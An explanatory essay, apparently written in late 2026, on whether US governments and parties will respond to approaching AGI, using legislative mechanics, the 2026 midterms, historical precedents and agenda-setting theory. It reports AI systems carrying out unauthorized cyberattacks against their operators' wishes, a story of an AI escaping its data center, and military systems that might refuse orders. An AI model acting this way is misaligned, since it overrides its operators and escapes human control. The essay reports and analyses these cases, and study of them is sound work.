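# How governments might respond as AGI approaches, and whether political parties would respond differently

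## What the question asks and who can act

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and most of the leading ones are American. As these companies get closer, governments have to decide whether to leave them alone, supervise them, order them to slow down, or take over part of the work. In the United States, this has become an ordinary political issue. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary safety accord with President Donald Trump, a Republican. Five weeks later the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to an Associated Press report that WPXI carried in December, Democrats intend to write binding safeguards, while Trump objects to anything that could hinder the industry.

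### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as highly autonomous AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition requires more autonomy than some others but less breadth, since "most" paid work leaves a good deal out. A company using it could announce AGI in good faith while a critic with a broader definition disagreed, also in good faith.

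Superintelligence usually means AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, though journalists often use the word for anything above human level. Since September 2026 it has also meant AI in general in Washington, because Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". A federal document about superintelligence may therefore be about ordinary AI, such as a chatbot that answers questions about passports.

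A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The companies that meet this definition change as the technology advances, so lawmakers who want to regulate them have to define the category by a number, such as an amount of computing power.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. The AI systems that carried out unauthorized cyberattacks in 2026 acted against their operators' wishes, but it is not clear whether the operators could reliably stop them. OpenAI argued in an essay of 30 November 2026, summarized in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), that even a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues exactly the aims its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has separately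 warned of power concentrating in a single person or company. A policy that reduces one of these dangers can increase the other. For example, a government that takes charge of an AI developer may make loss of control less likely but concentration of power more likely.

### Three meanings of "near AGI"

When people say that a company is near AGI, they may be repeating the company's own claim, reporting an outside measurement, or describing what a government has concluded, and in 2026 these three differed.

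Altman expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI before the end of the year, and Mark Chen, who leads its research, estimates that the company is about 80% of the way there. Both spoke to TIME for Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026). The percentage is an internal estimate, as Infobae points out, and there is no agreed scale behind it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and announced the beginning of the "AGI era". Such claims deserve some weight because a developer sees its unreleased models before anyone else does. But a developer also has reasons to make them early, and 凤凰网's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), on a Chinese news portal, links Altman's date to the stock-market listing that OpenAI plans for 2027.

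Outside measurement has problems too, as a dispute over the test ARC-AGI-3 showed in August. The test puts an AI agent in an unfamiliar game on a 64-by-64 grid without telling it the rules or the goal. The chipmaker Nvidia announced a perfect score using Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model that scores 30.16% by itself. Nvidia's engineers had not altered the model, but they had built software around it that added a memory that persists when the model's working context fills up and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck repeating itself. A few hours later François Chollet, the test's creator, objected that Nvidia had scored 100% on the public demonstration games, which is not the same as 100% on the benchmark. Even a perfect score on the benchmark itself would not show how close anyone is to AGI, because skill at unfamiliar games is a small part of intellectual work.

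A government's judgement is a decision by officials that a system is dangerous or valuable enough for the state to step in. It need not follow from either of the others. Trump's renaming order of 29 September brought the strongest term in the vocabulary into official use, but Franzen (2026) notes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the order initially kept the existing statutory definition of AI and did not establish that any current system surpasses human intelligence. Conversely, officials might restrict a model because it is good at breaking into computer networks, without ever asking whether it counts as AGI. Senator Bernie Sanders said in December that AI development should be considered a national emergency, but the president, not a senator, has the power to declare one.

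A proposal in OpenAI's November essay might bring the three closer together. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, which the company favours basing on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and OpenAI regards it as the nearest thing to a model's IQ. The company promises to publish its own progress on this measure. A government that used these figures would have to trust the developer's calculations unless outside auditors could repeat them.

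### How far AI has come

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It records how long a skilled person needs for each task, most of them in software, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put that length at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025; a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, though METR considers measurements above that length unreliable with its present tasks. The length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but growth has been faster since 2024, with a doubling roughly every four months according to estimates that the UK AI Security Institute and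 Anthropic published in mid-2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told TIME that automating the work of an AI researcher is one of the company's research goals, as Infobae reports. In October 2025 the company set March 2028 as its target for a full automated researcher, to be preceded by an "automated research intern".

Dates for AGI depend heavily on how the speaker defines it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said on an earnings call in August that for many tasks the industry can already claim to have achieved it. 凤凰网 reports that he also said on the call that the industry has not agreed on what intelligence is, let alone how to measure AGI. Altman, by his own test, puts AGI at the end of 2026. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports his December prediction that progress, which sped up in 2026, will speed up again in 2027.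 He has a product to sell, but so did those who made earlier predictions that METR's figures have since borne out in direction if not in detail.

### How the United States government acts

The president can act fastest, because an executive order, which is a written instruction to federal agencies, needs no vote in Congress and can take effect the day the president signs it. The president needs authority for the order from the Constitution or an existing statute, and cannot use it to spend money that Congress has not provided. The next president can cancel it with another order, as Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's main order on AI. The September accord with the companies is weaker still, because it relies on corporate commitments and creates no regulator. A company that abandoned it would break no law.

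Agency rules bind companies directly. An agency may issue one only where a statute gives it the power, and it normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and answer the serious ones, which commonly takes a year or more. If the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. The slow procedure also makes a rule harder to repeal, since a new administration must go through the same steps and defend its reasons in court. Recent rules are easier to undo, because the Congressional Review Act lets both chambers cancel them by simple majority if the president signs the resolution or Congress overrides his veto.

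Statutes last longest. They stay in force until Congress repeals them, a court strikes them down or they expire. A new president cannot revoke a statute, though an unwilling one can enforce it weakly. To enact one, both chambers must pass the same text, and either the president must accept it or two-thirds of those voting in each chamber must override his veto.

Before getting that far, most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can block a bill that the majority supports, a practice known as the filibuster. Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, traces it to a change in the Senate's rules in 1806; the Constitution does not mention it. Budget bills on spending and taxes can pass with 51 votes through a procedure called reconciliation, but strict limits on their contents make it poorly suited to safety rules. Senators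 also confirm presidential nominees by simple majority. And 51 senators could set aside the 60-vote rule by establishing a new precedent, a move known as the nuclear option.

### Who holds office

Trump is president until 20 January 2029, and Republicans control both chambers of Congress until the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the midterms of 3 November. Republicans went into the election with a 53–47 Senate majority (Scripps News, 2026, *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans*). Democrats won 56 Senate seats, counting two senators who caucus with the party (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). In the House, they had 260 seats as of 4 December, with two Louisiana races to be decided by runoffs this month (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority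 in More Than 30 Years*).

| | House of Representatives | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Seats from January 2027 | Democrats 260, Republicans 173, two undecided | Democrats 56, Republicans 44 |
| Votes to pass a bill | 218 | 51 |
| Votes to end debate on most bills | no 60-vote rule | 60 (Democrats are 4 short) |
| Votes to override a veto, if all members vote | 290 (Democrats are 30 short) | 67 (Democrats are 11 short) |

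Hakeem Jeffries is in line to become speaker of the House when members vote on 3 January. Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer on 1 December to lead their majority. His defeated challenger, Chris Van Hollen, wanted to end the filibuster, while Schumer has refused to commit either way since the election. Ending it would have a limited effect on AI legislation. Without the filibuster, Democrats could send Trump a bill that no Republican supports, but he could veto it, and overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. With the filibuster in place, a bill that Trump is willing to sign needs only four Republican senators.

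In *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader*, Shutt and Figueroa quote Trump's prediction in November that he would veto bill after bill for a month or so and then start naming his terms. Democrats can bargain with legislation that the government cannot do without, such as annual spending bills. They can also investigate the administration and block its nominees without his consent. It is less certain how they will use this leverage. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) describes a 100-day agenda built around living costs, health coverage and oversight of the administration. Several AI bills are circulating, but WPXI reports no consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

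### Two separate questions

Whether and when a government acts on AGI is a separate question from whether the party in power changes what it does, and evidence on one can mislead about the other. A Democratic and a Republican administration might both ignore the danger until the same disaster forced them to act, and then respond quite differently. Or they might disagree in speeches for years but adopt the same controls once officials had read the same intelligence reports.

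In the American record, the effect of party is hard to separate from the effect of advances in AI. Biden left office in January 2025, before models could work for hours at a stretch, and those models arrived under Trump. A difference between the two presidents' policies may therefore reflect party, the individual president, or what AI could do at the time. From January, divided government will make the effect of party even harder to isolate, because any AI statute will need support from both parties.

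How much party matters also depends on when AGI arrives. If OpenAI's timetable is right, Trump will still be president, and the useful evidence is what he has done and what this Congress can make him accept. If AGI is still twenty years off, Americans will hold five more presidential elections first. Laws and agencies that outlast a change of president would then matter more than the views of anyone now in the White House.

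## Would governments notice in time? Arguments since 2013

A party's views on AI make little difference until officials accept that they have a decision to make. In 2013, when AGI was a fringe subject in politics, Luke Muehlhauser asked in an online essay whether the world's leading decision-makers in government and business could handle the creation of human-level AI without special efforts by people who had studied the danger. At the time, he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI more capable than humans.

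### The argument for hope

Muehlhauser set out a case for optimism and credited its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. He did not endorse it himself, and he noted that Shulman might not either. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If visible signals come before AGI, elites will probably take safety measures.
2. Visible signals will probably come before AGI.
3. Elites will therefore probably take safety measures.
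4. If they take safety measures, they will handle AGI well enough.

The essay cites effective work on asteroid risk and large government spending on climate change as evidence that elites respond to visible signals. It adds that selfish people have reason to care about AI safety, since an AI disaster would hurt them too. It argues that the signals should be visible because new ideas in AI often take years of adjustment to pay off, and because progress in fields such as speech and vision has mostly been smooth. It also argues that leaders could handle AGI well because they can find good experts by crude markers such as Nobel Prizes, early AI systems may help make later ones safe, and arms races may not be insurmountable.

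Muehlhauser doubted every premise. He argued that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, citing the 2008 financial crisis and the Iraq War as examples. He put the chance that AGI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10%. He also expected any safety measures elites did take to be insufficient.

In reply, one of his readers argued that selfishness doesn't help, because a country or company that slows down bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit, as with cutting carbon emissions. Another predicted that methods of control that work on weak AI, such as reward and punishment, would fail on AI more capable than people, but that their early success would reassure leaders. If so, visible signals could make officials less careful. More hopefully, a reader pointed out that the public already knew the idea of dangerous AI, whereas climate campaigners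 had to persuade people that there was a threat.

In a follow-up, *Elites and AI* (2013), Muehlhauser gave "probably not" as his answer at the time and collected other people's opinions, which he stressed were not a representative sample. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, expected it to become clear, perhaps years ahead, that AGI was coming, and expected governments to grow more concerned as it did. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, thought elites might scramble to slow AI down at the last minute, but too late to make a difference. Both men allow for governments noticing, but they disagree about whether enough time would remain afterwards.

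Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was the most confident of the optimists. He was impressed that armies had used only two nuclear weapons although more than 10,000 existed, and he expected concern about AI to spread from scientists to policy advisers well before AGI was imminent. Critics answered that the Cold War had included several near misses and that low-ranking officers, rather than elites, had kept some of them from escalating. One reader of the follow-up passed on a remark by Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who had found politicians thoughtful and well-meaning but preoccupied with beating the other party. The reader concluded that how AI was framed could matter a great deal, which raised an early version of the question of whether parties would respond differently.

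MIRI then asked Sinick to study how policy-makers had handled comparable events, and published his first findings in *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) after he had looked at only a few cases. He examined the Cuban missile crisis and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer too briefly to support even tentative conclusions, so the dispute still rested on general impressions.

### Barnett and Schubert on inattentive humanity

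In a November 2023 essay, Matthew Barnett, who studied trends in AI, argued that events had settled much of the question. He criticized what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity, the usually unstated belief that society would miss the danger until too late or do little about it. One of his examples was a story by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, in which an AI system tries to escape its data center and the public forgets about it as quickly as it would an oil spill. The philosopher Stefan Schubert had objected that people understand oil spills and do not expect them to grow more dangerous every year. An accident with a poorly understood and rapidly improving technology, he argued, would frighten them much more.

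Barnett thought that 2023 had proved Schubert right. That year, leading scientists signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction, Congress held hearings, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety, and President Biden issued an executive order. All this happened while AI was still doing relatively little harm. He attributed the attention mainly to impressive new language models rather than to campaigning by safety advocates, which suggested that attention would grow as the models improved.

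He argued more broadly that people think ahead and often listen to experts, that AI would improve over years rather than overnight, and that most people already care about not being killed. He therefore expected regulation to become stricter and broader as AI grew more capable. He gave a 60–90% probability that before 2035 the United States would require sensible checks for deception in the most powerful models, such as testing a model in a simulation or using a second model as a lie detector. He worried more about bad rules than about a lack of rules. As a precedent, he cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which passed with strong support from both parties and made it illegal to bypass digital locks even where no one infringed a copyright. Critics blame it for discouraging research on cryptography.

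*Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert, 2016) gave a more general reason to doubt predictions that officials will neglect a danger. It proposed that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster, and called this error sleepwalk bias. One reason for the bias is that it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will interrupt it. Another is that forecasters confuse predictions with warnings. A person who predicts a catastrophe may mean that it will happen unless someone acts, and if the prediction alarms people enough, they act and make it false.

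But Schubert did not claim that people always wake up in time. He listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- It is uncertain or hard to observe. He gave the financial crisis as an example and AGI as a possible one.
- Voters care more about immediate problems, as with climate change.
- Conflict or free-riding gets in the way.
- The technical problem is harder than it first looked.

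AGI might meet all of them. If it does, Schubert's argument is little reassurance about AI, even if it holds for disasters in general. His readers also gave examples of people failing despite having plenty of time, such as the month of diplomacy before the First World War. One reader noted that nobody has a representative sample of past warnings, so it is hard to say how common the bias is.

### Early enough, and for the right reason

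Barnett's essay was aimed partly at Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who wrote in 2017 that there would be no fire alarm for AGI, meaning no event after which everyone would know it was time to act. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had pictured a small team building an AI in a basement and the AI then rapidly improving itself, a scenario in which governments would have had little to notice.

By 2025 Yudkowsky's pessimism no longer depended on that picture. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, answers that it depends on how governments get involved and how soon. It reports that policymakers in Washington often assume the companies have their AI under control, while people in the industry assume that regulation will fix the problem. Google's chief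 executive, for example, had called the underlying risk fairly high but suggested that a higher risk would make humanity more likely to rally. An AI policy adviser told Yudkowsky and Soares that, as of June 2025, most of Congress did not seem to believe the companies when they said they were working on superintelligence. Even officials who are well informed about AI policy may prepare for the wrong thing if they think the companies are only competing to build better chatbots.

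A disaster might not correct the mistake. In another supplement, *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any AI disaster people survive will probably involve a system much weaker than superintelligence, and so people will draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies could say that the danger came from bad people and that society needed better AI to defend itself. They also argue that AI failures are hard to diagnose. NASA's engineers could identify the probable cause of the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew in 1967 because they understood every part of the spacecraft. AI developers, they say, cannot trace a model's misbehaviour in this way and instead retrain the model until it misbehaves less often.

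Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as a precedent. Millions of people died, and experts could not rule out a laboratory leak, yet governments did not ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Soares had drawn a similar lesson from the pandemic in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an opening. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a disaster mostly helps people who have a plan ready.

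*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an essay from the summer of 2026, lists the conditions an event must meet to produce effective action. It must be likely to occur, come early enough, and be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a workable policy must be available. An engineered pandemic would be vivid and sudden, but investigators might never prove that AI had contributed, and doctors would probably use AI to fight it. A cyberattack on a power grid would be easier to link to AI, but it could lead to more spending on AI for defence. The essay concludes that there may well be no event that provokes an adequate response.

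The essay's standard is demanding because it advocates a halt to the development of more capable AI and treats other responses as inadequate. A government that responded to a cyberattack with licences and inspections would not meet that standard, but it would confirm Barnett's prediction. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous AI is rather than how attentive governments are.

### Three past dangers

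Historical cases can at least show how long governments take to respond. The table gives the time between the first formal expert warning to the US government and the first federal measure with a penalty for disobeying it, such as the loss of a research grant.

| Danger | First warning | First binding measure | Lag | Votes in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Einstein's letter, August 1939 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | 7 years | Senate by voice vote; House 265–79, with support from both parties |
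| Recombinant DNA | Letter from Paul Berg's committee, July 1974 | Research guidelines, June 1976 | 2 years | None on the guidelines; later bills failed |
| Climate change | Report by Lyndon Johnson's science advisers, November 1965 | Limits on emissions from new cars, April 2010 | 44 years | None on the limits; in 2009 a House bill passed 219–212, with eight Republicans in favour |

Three cases cannot establish a rule, and they are famous partly because someone gave a clear warning. Such foresight seems rare. For its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), the research group AI Impacts spent 10 to 20 hours on 20 leads. It found no clear example of people tackling a severe, complex problem decades ahead without wider scientific concern or experience of similar problems.

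#### Nuclear weapons

According to AI Impacts, the physicist Leo Szilard had patented the nuclear chain reaction and anticipated its use in explosives by 1934, and by 1936 he had persuaded the British military to keep the patent secret. He is the usual example of a scientist who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced its risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a study by Katja Grace that examined whether the story was true and what it implied for AI.

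Szilard's best-known warning was a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which he persuaded Albert Einstein to write because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* dates the letter to 2 August 1939. Roosevelt received it in October and set up a committee on uranium that month, but its first research budget was only $6,000. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, began in 1942.

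So the government noticed early and responded by building the weapon. It had been warned that a rival might get there first, which is a reason to go faster. The scientists had much less success when they later tried to influence how the government used the bomb. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis's study of that failure. He accepts its more modest lesson, that experts who want influence must understand the institutions they deal with. He is less sure of its bolder claim that only the person making a decision can reliably affect it.

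Legal control came after the bomb had destroyed two cities. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Harry Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created a civilian commission and gave the government a monopoly on the material for bombs. Congress argued mainly about whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge. The Senate passed the bill by voice vote, so there is no record of how the parties divided. In the House it got 265 votes, more than the Democrats had seats, so some Republicans must have voted for it.

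The comparison with AI fails most obviously on ownership. In 1946 the government already owned the factories, the materials and the secrets, so the act took little away from private companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that AI development is a private business with very little government oversight. Its owners can lobby, sue or move. There was also no dispute about whether an atomic bomb worked, whereas there is no agreed way to measure whether a system is AGI.

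#### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some worried that they might create a new disease. In July 1974 a committee of eleven scientists under Paul Berg, working through the National Academy of Sciences, asked researchers around the world to stop certain experiments. It also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and consider guidelines. Scientists had written to the academy about the problem a year earlier, but the academy is a private body that advises the government.

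The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed on precautions for most experiments and continued to rule out the most dangerous. In June 1976, under the Republican president Gerald Ford, NIH issued guidelines that prohibited some experiments and required stronger laboratory containment for riskier ones. His Democratic successor, Jimmy Carter, kept the guidelines and supported legislation to cover private companies. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978, when Democrats controlled both chambers, but passed none. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, and later evidence suggested that most of the work was less dangerous than they had feared. NIH began to relax the rules in 1978. The issue never divided the parties in a lasting way.

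This is the most encouraging of the three cases, but it may be the least like AI. The people doing the experiments raised the alarm themselves, and few of them yet had much money at stake. Most depended on federal grants, so NIH could make its guidelines binding without a new law. For private companies, compliance was voluntary. Frontier AI developers are in the same position as those companies. Some of their researchers ask for regulation, but the government cannot control the developers by threatening to withdraw research grants.

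#### Climate change

In November 1965 Lyndon Johnson's science advisers told him that carbon dioxide from burning fuel might noticeably change the climate by 2000. Little followed for two decades. The subject became prominent in 1988, after a hot summer and testimony by the NASA scientist James Hansen, but it was not yet a party issue. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised during that year's presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1992 he signed the United Nations climate treaty, which set no binding limits on emissions, and the Senate approved it without a roll-call vote.

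Resistance began when governments discussed emissions limits that would cost money. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy or bind rich countries but not poor ones. In Gallup's polls of the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that warming had already begun, but by 2008 the gap was more than 30 percentage points. Some Republican leaders still supported limits that year, including the party's presidential candidate, John McCain, who campaigned for a cap on emissions. A year later only eight House Republicans voted for a bill that would have imposed one, and the Senate never voted on it. In 2022 Congress passed a large package of climate spending without any Republican votes.

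Scholars disagree about how much each cause contributed to the split. States that produce coal and oil had the most to lose, and they became more Republican. Fossil-fuel companies paid for campaigns that questioned the science. Al Gore, a Democratic vice-president, became the best-known advocate of action, which gave voters a party cue, a signal from political leaders that people use to form their own views. The timing suggests that agreement was easiest while nobody had to vote for expensive rules. AI may be at a similar stage, since Congress has held many hearings but has not yet imposed serious costs on the largest developers.

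The first binding federal limits on greenhouse gases came without a new law. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the Clean Air Act covered these gases, and the Environmental Protection Agency limited emissions from new cars in 2010. California had passed its own law on emissions in 2006. In February 2026, Trump's administration revoked the scientific finding behind the federal limits. This legal basis for the rules, which came after a lag of 44 years, had been in place for less than 17 years.

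Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958 and agree on the numbers, so the lack of an agreed measurement cannot explain this delay. A good measure of AI capability would therefore help governments but would not make them act. In other respects the comparison is too gloomy. Cutting emissions affects nearly every household and industry, while rules for frontier AI could apply to a handful of companies. Warming also does most of its damage long after today's politicians retire, whereas those now in office will have to deal with the results of AI if its developers are right about their timetables.

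### The predictions and the record to 2026

The optimists were right that AI would attract attention. Signs of progress have been visible for years, from public chatbots to the steady growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, and no team has built AGI unnoticed. In 2013, Muehlhauser reasonably put the chance that AGI would come without such signs at more than 10%, but so far there have been signs. Sinick also correctly expected concern to spread from scientists to policy advisers.

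Barnett's prediction of steadily stricter rules has done worse. The first binding federal measure was Biden's order of October 2023, which required companies that trained large models to share the results of safety tests with the government. It came five months after the Senate hearing of May 2023, where Sam Altman and other witnesses warned about AI. Measured from that hearing, the response was faster than in any of the historical cases. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, the order was the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI. Trump cancelled it after fifteen months, and Congress has not passed a law to replace it. Federal rules therefore became weaker while the models became much more capable. Barnett's forecast about checks for deception runs to 2035 and could still come true.

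Yudkowsky and Soares were too pessimistic in expecting that further attempts by AI systems to escape control would hardly be news. The unauthorized cyberattacks of 2026 were widely reported, and the president and six companies signed their safety accord that autumn. Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that governments had not responded seriously is still reasonable, because the accord is voluntary. They also wrote in August 2025 that Congress mostly did not believe in superintelligence, but at least one senator now calls AI development a national emergency.

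It is too early to judge whether Wei Dai was right about a last-minute scramble, because nobody knows when AGI will arrive. If binding federal law took as long to follow the 2023 hearing as it took to follow Einstein's letter, it would arrive in 2030. At the pace of climate policy, it would arrive in 2067. OpenAI expects to have AGI several years before the earlier date.

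## How the danger from AI reached the political agenda

In 2023, members of Congress heard that AI might cause human extinction, but they passed no law to prevent it. When they heard much the same warning in September 2026, dozens of them called for urgent action within three days. Political scientists have long studied such jumps in attention, and two of their theories help to explain why a government can know about a danger for years before it acts.

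### Two theories of political attention

In a 1984 book on how issues reach the American government's agenda, the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely independent streams of activity. In the problem stream, officials and the public come to see some condition as a problem that government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and work out whether they are practical. The politics stream consists of elections, party control, interest groups and the national mood. When the streams come together, a policy window opens, usually briefly, and people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs can push forward a proposal they have kept ready. The proposal may be much older than the problem it ends up addressing.

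*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later amendments to the theory. One that matters a good deal for AI distinguishes an agenda window from a decision window. In an agenda window, officials take up a subject because a problem has been linked to a proposal. In a decision window, vote counts, party dynamics and veto powers determine whether they adopt a policy.

A focusing event is a sudden, visible incident that puts a problem on the agenda. Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition so researchers could test it, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster*. In his version, the event is sudden, fairly rare, and either causes harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls on an identifiable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda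 Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated their field.

Disasters attract attention more reliably than they lead to new laws. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings attract intense attention but seldom change policy, partly because rival groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single event rarely creates an opportunity to change policy, and that such opportunities arise as experience of a problem accumulates.

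In their 1993 book, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why most policies hardly change for years and then change dramatically, a pattern known as punctuated equilibrium. Officials cannot attend to everything, so they leave most subjects to small groups of insiders, such as a congressional committee and the industry it oversees. Baumgartner and Jones called this arrangement a policy monopoly. The insiders control both how people define the issue and who gets to decide it. The monopoly breaks down when outsiders redefine the issue or take it somewhere else, such as a court or a new committee. Change can then be rapid, because each newcomer attracts more attention.

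### From alarm to competition, 2023–2025

The attention to AI in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT was closer to a powerful symbol that catches on, which Kingdon also allowed for, than to a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it did no obvious harm to any particular community. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told NOTUS for *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* that he had asked Nancy Pelosi around that time what she hoped to accomplish after stepping down as the Democrats' leader in the House. He said she answered that AI was the most important issue Congress would face.

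In 2024 House leaders appointed twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats to a task force on AI. It produced a 253-page report with 85 recommendations. AI was now on the agenda, but no election or disaster forced members to choose among the recommendations. In November 2026 Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, was still complaining that Congress had made too little progress since Democrats formed a working group three years earlier, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

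Public concern may also reach Congress on some AI issues but not others. A 2024 study by Schiff, summarized by Signé, compared attention to AI on social media with attention among policymakers. The public led policymakers only when discussing AI's economic effects, not its ethics. If extinction risk works the way ethical issues do, voters may find it easier to get a response about jobs than about extinction.

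By late 2024 the subject had been redefined as a race with China. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI at least as smart as people (*US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, a reposted news report). Michael Kuiken, one of its commissioners, argued in an interview with Axios that the United States had to reach AGI first (*US-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025). Axios found that both parties were broadly keen to outcompete China and had little interest in regulating the industry.

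AGI therefore stayed on the agenda, but politicians now saw it as a technology to win rather than a danger to control. Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt had a similar effect, because its warning about atomic bombs helped lead to the American programme to build them. The new view of AGI also favoured the AI companies, because anyone who proposed slowing them down now had to explain why this would not help China.

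The older worry persisted. In June 2025 the House committee on competition with China held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Most of the talk was about winning, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained about in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, though some of the questions about AGI impressed him. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes several. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether a loss of control in any country could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had frightened many of his colleagues. In January 2026 another Republican, Blake Moore, said he worried that talk of winning the race with China was already becoming less persuasive, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026).

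### What the Biden White House believed

Some officials in the executive branch were more convinced than most of Congress that AGI was coming. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former adviser on AI, described their thinking in a March 2025 podcast interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times. He disliked the term AGI, but he expected extraordinarily capable systems that would fit it within a few years, quite likely while Trump was president. He stressed the consequences for espionage, cyberattacks and military power, and thought it essential for the United States to stay ahead of China. He also defended the administration's preference for voluntary safety testing. When Klein pressed him on what the government should do about lost jobs, Buchanan had no detailed plan.

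Readers on the forum LessWrong disputed the claim in the interview's title, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. One argued that a government that truly believed AGI was coming would have taken over the companies or banned the work. Another pointed out that Buchanan was describing the previous administration, and that Trump's had deliberately broken with it. A third thought "the government" was too large and incoherent to know anything so complicated.

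These objections to the title are fair, and one adviser's recollections cannot establish what the president or his cabinet believed. But if the account is accurate, lack of information was not the main obstacle. The White House had been watching the trend in AI capabilities, which Kingdon would have called an indicator, and expected it to continue. However, it had no public emergency to point to and no agreed bill, and voters then elected an opponent of its approach.

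### The attack, the resignation and the essay

Members of Congress were becoming uneasy about AI before the summer of 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a House roundtable in April where they raised what were still separate complaints about chatbots that handle sensitive government data, AI-made pornography, and military systems that might refuse to use lethal force.

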